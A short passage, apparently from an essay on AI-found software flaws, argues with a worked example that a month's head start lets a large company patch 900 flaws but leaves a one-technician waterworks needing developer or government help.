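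The head start also has to last long enough for defenders to make repairs. Suppose the model finds 900 flaws in the software of a large company that can repair 30 a day. The company will have fixed all of them after a month. If a town waterworks has the same 900 flaws, and its only technician can repair one a week, the technician will fix about four during a month's head start. The rest would take another 17 years, so the developer or the government would have to make the repairs for the waterworks.
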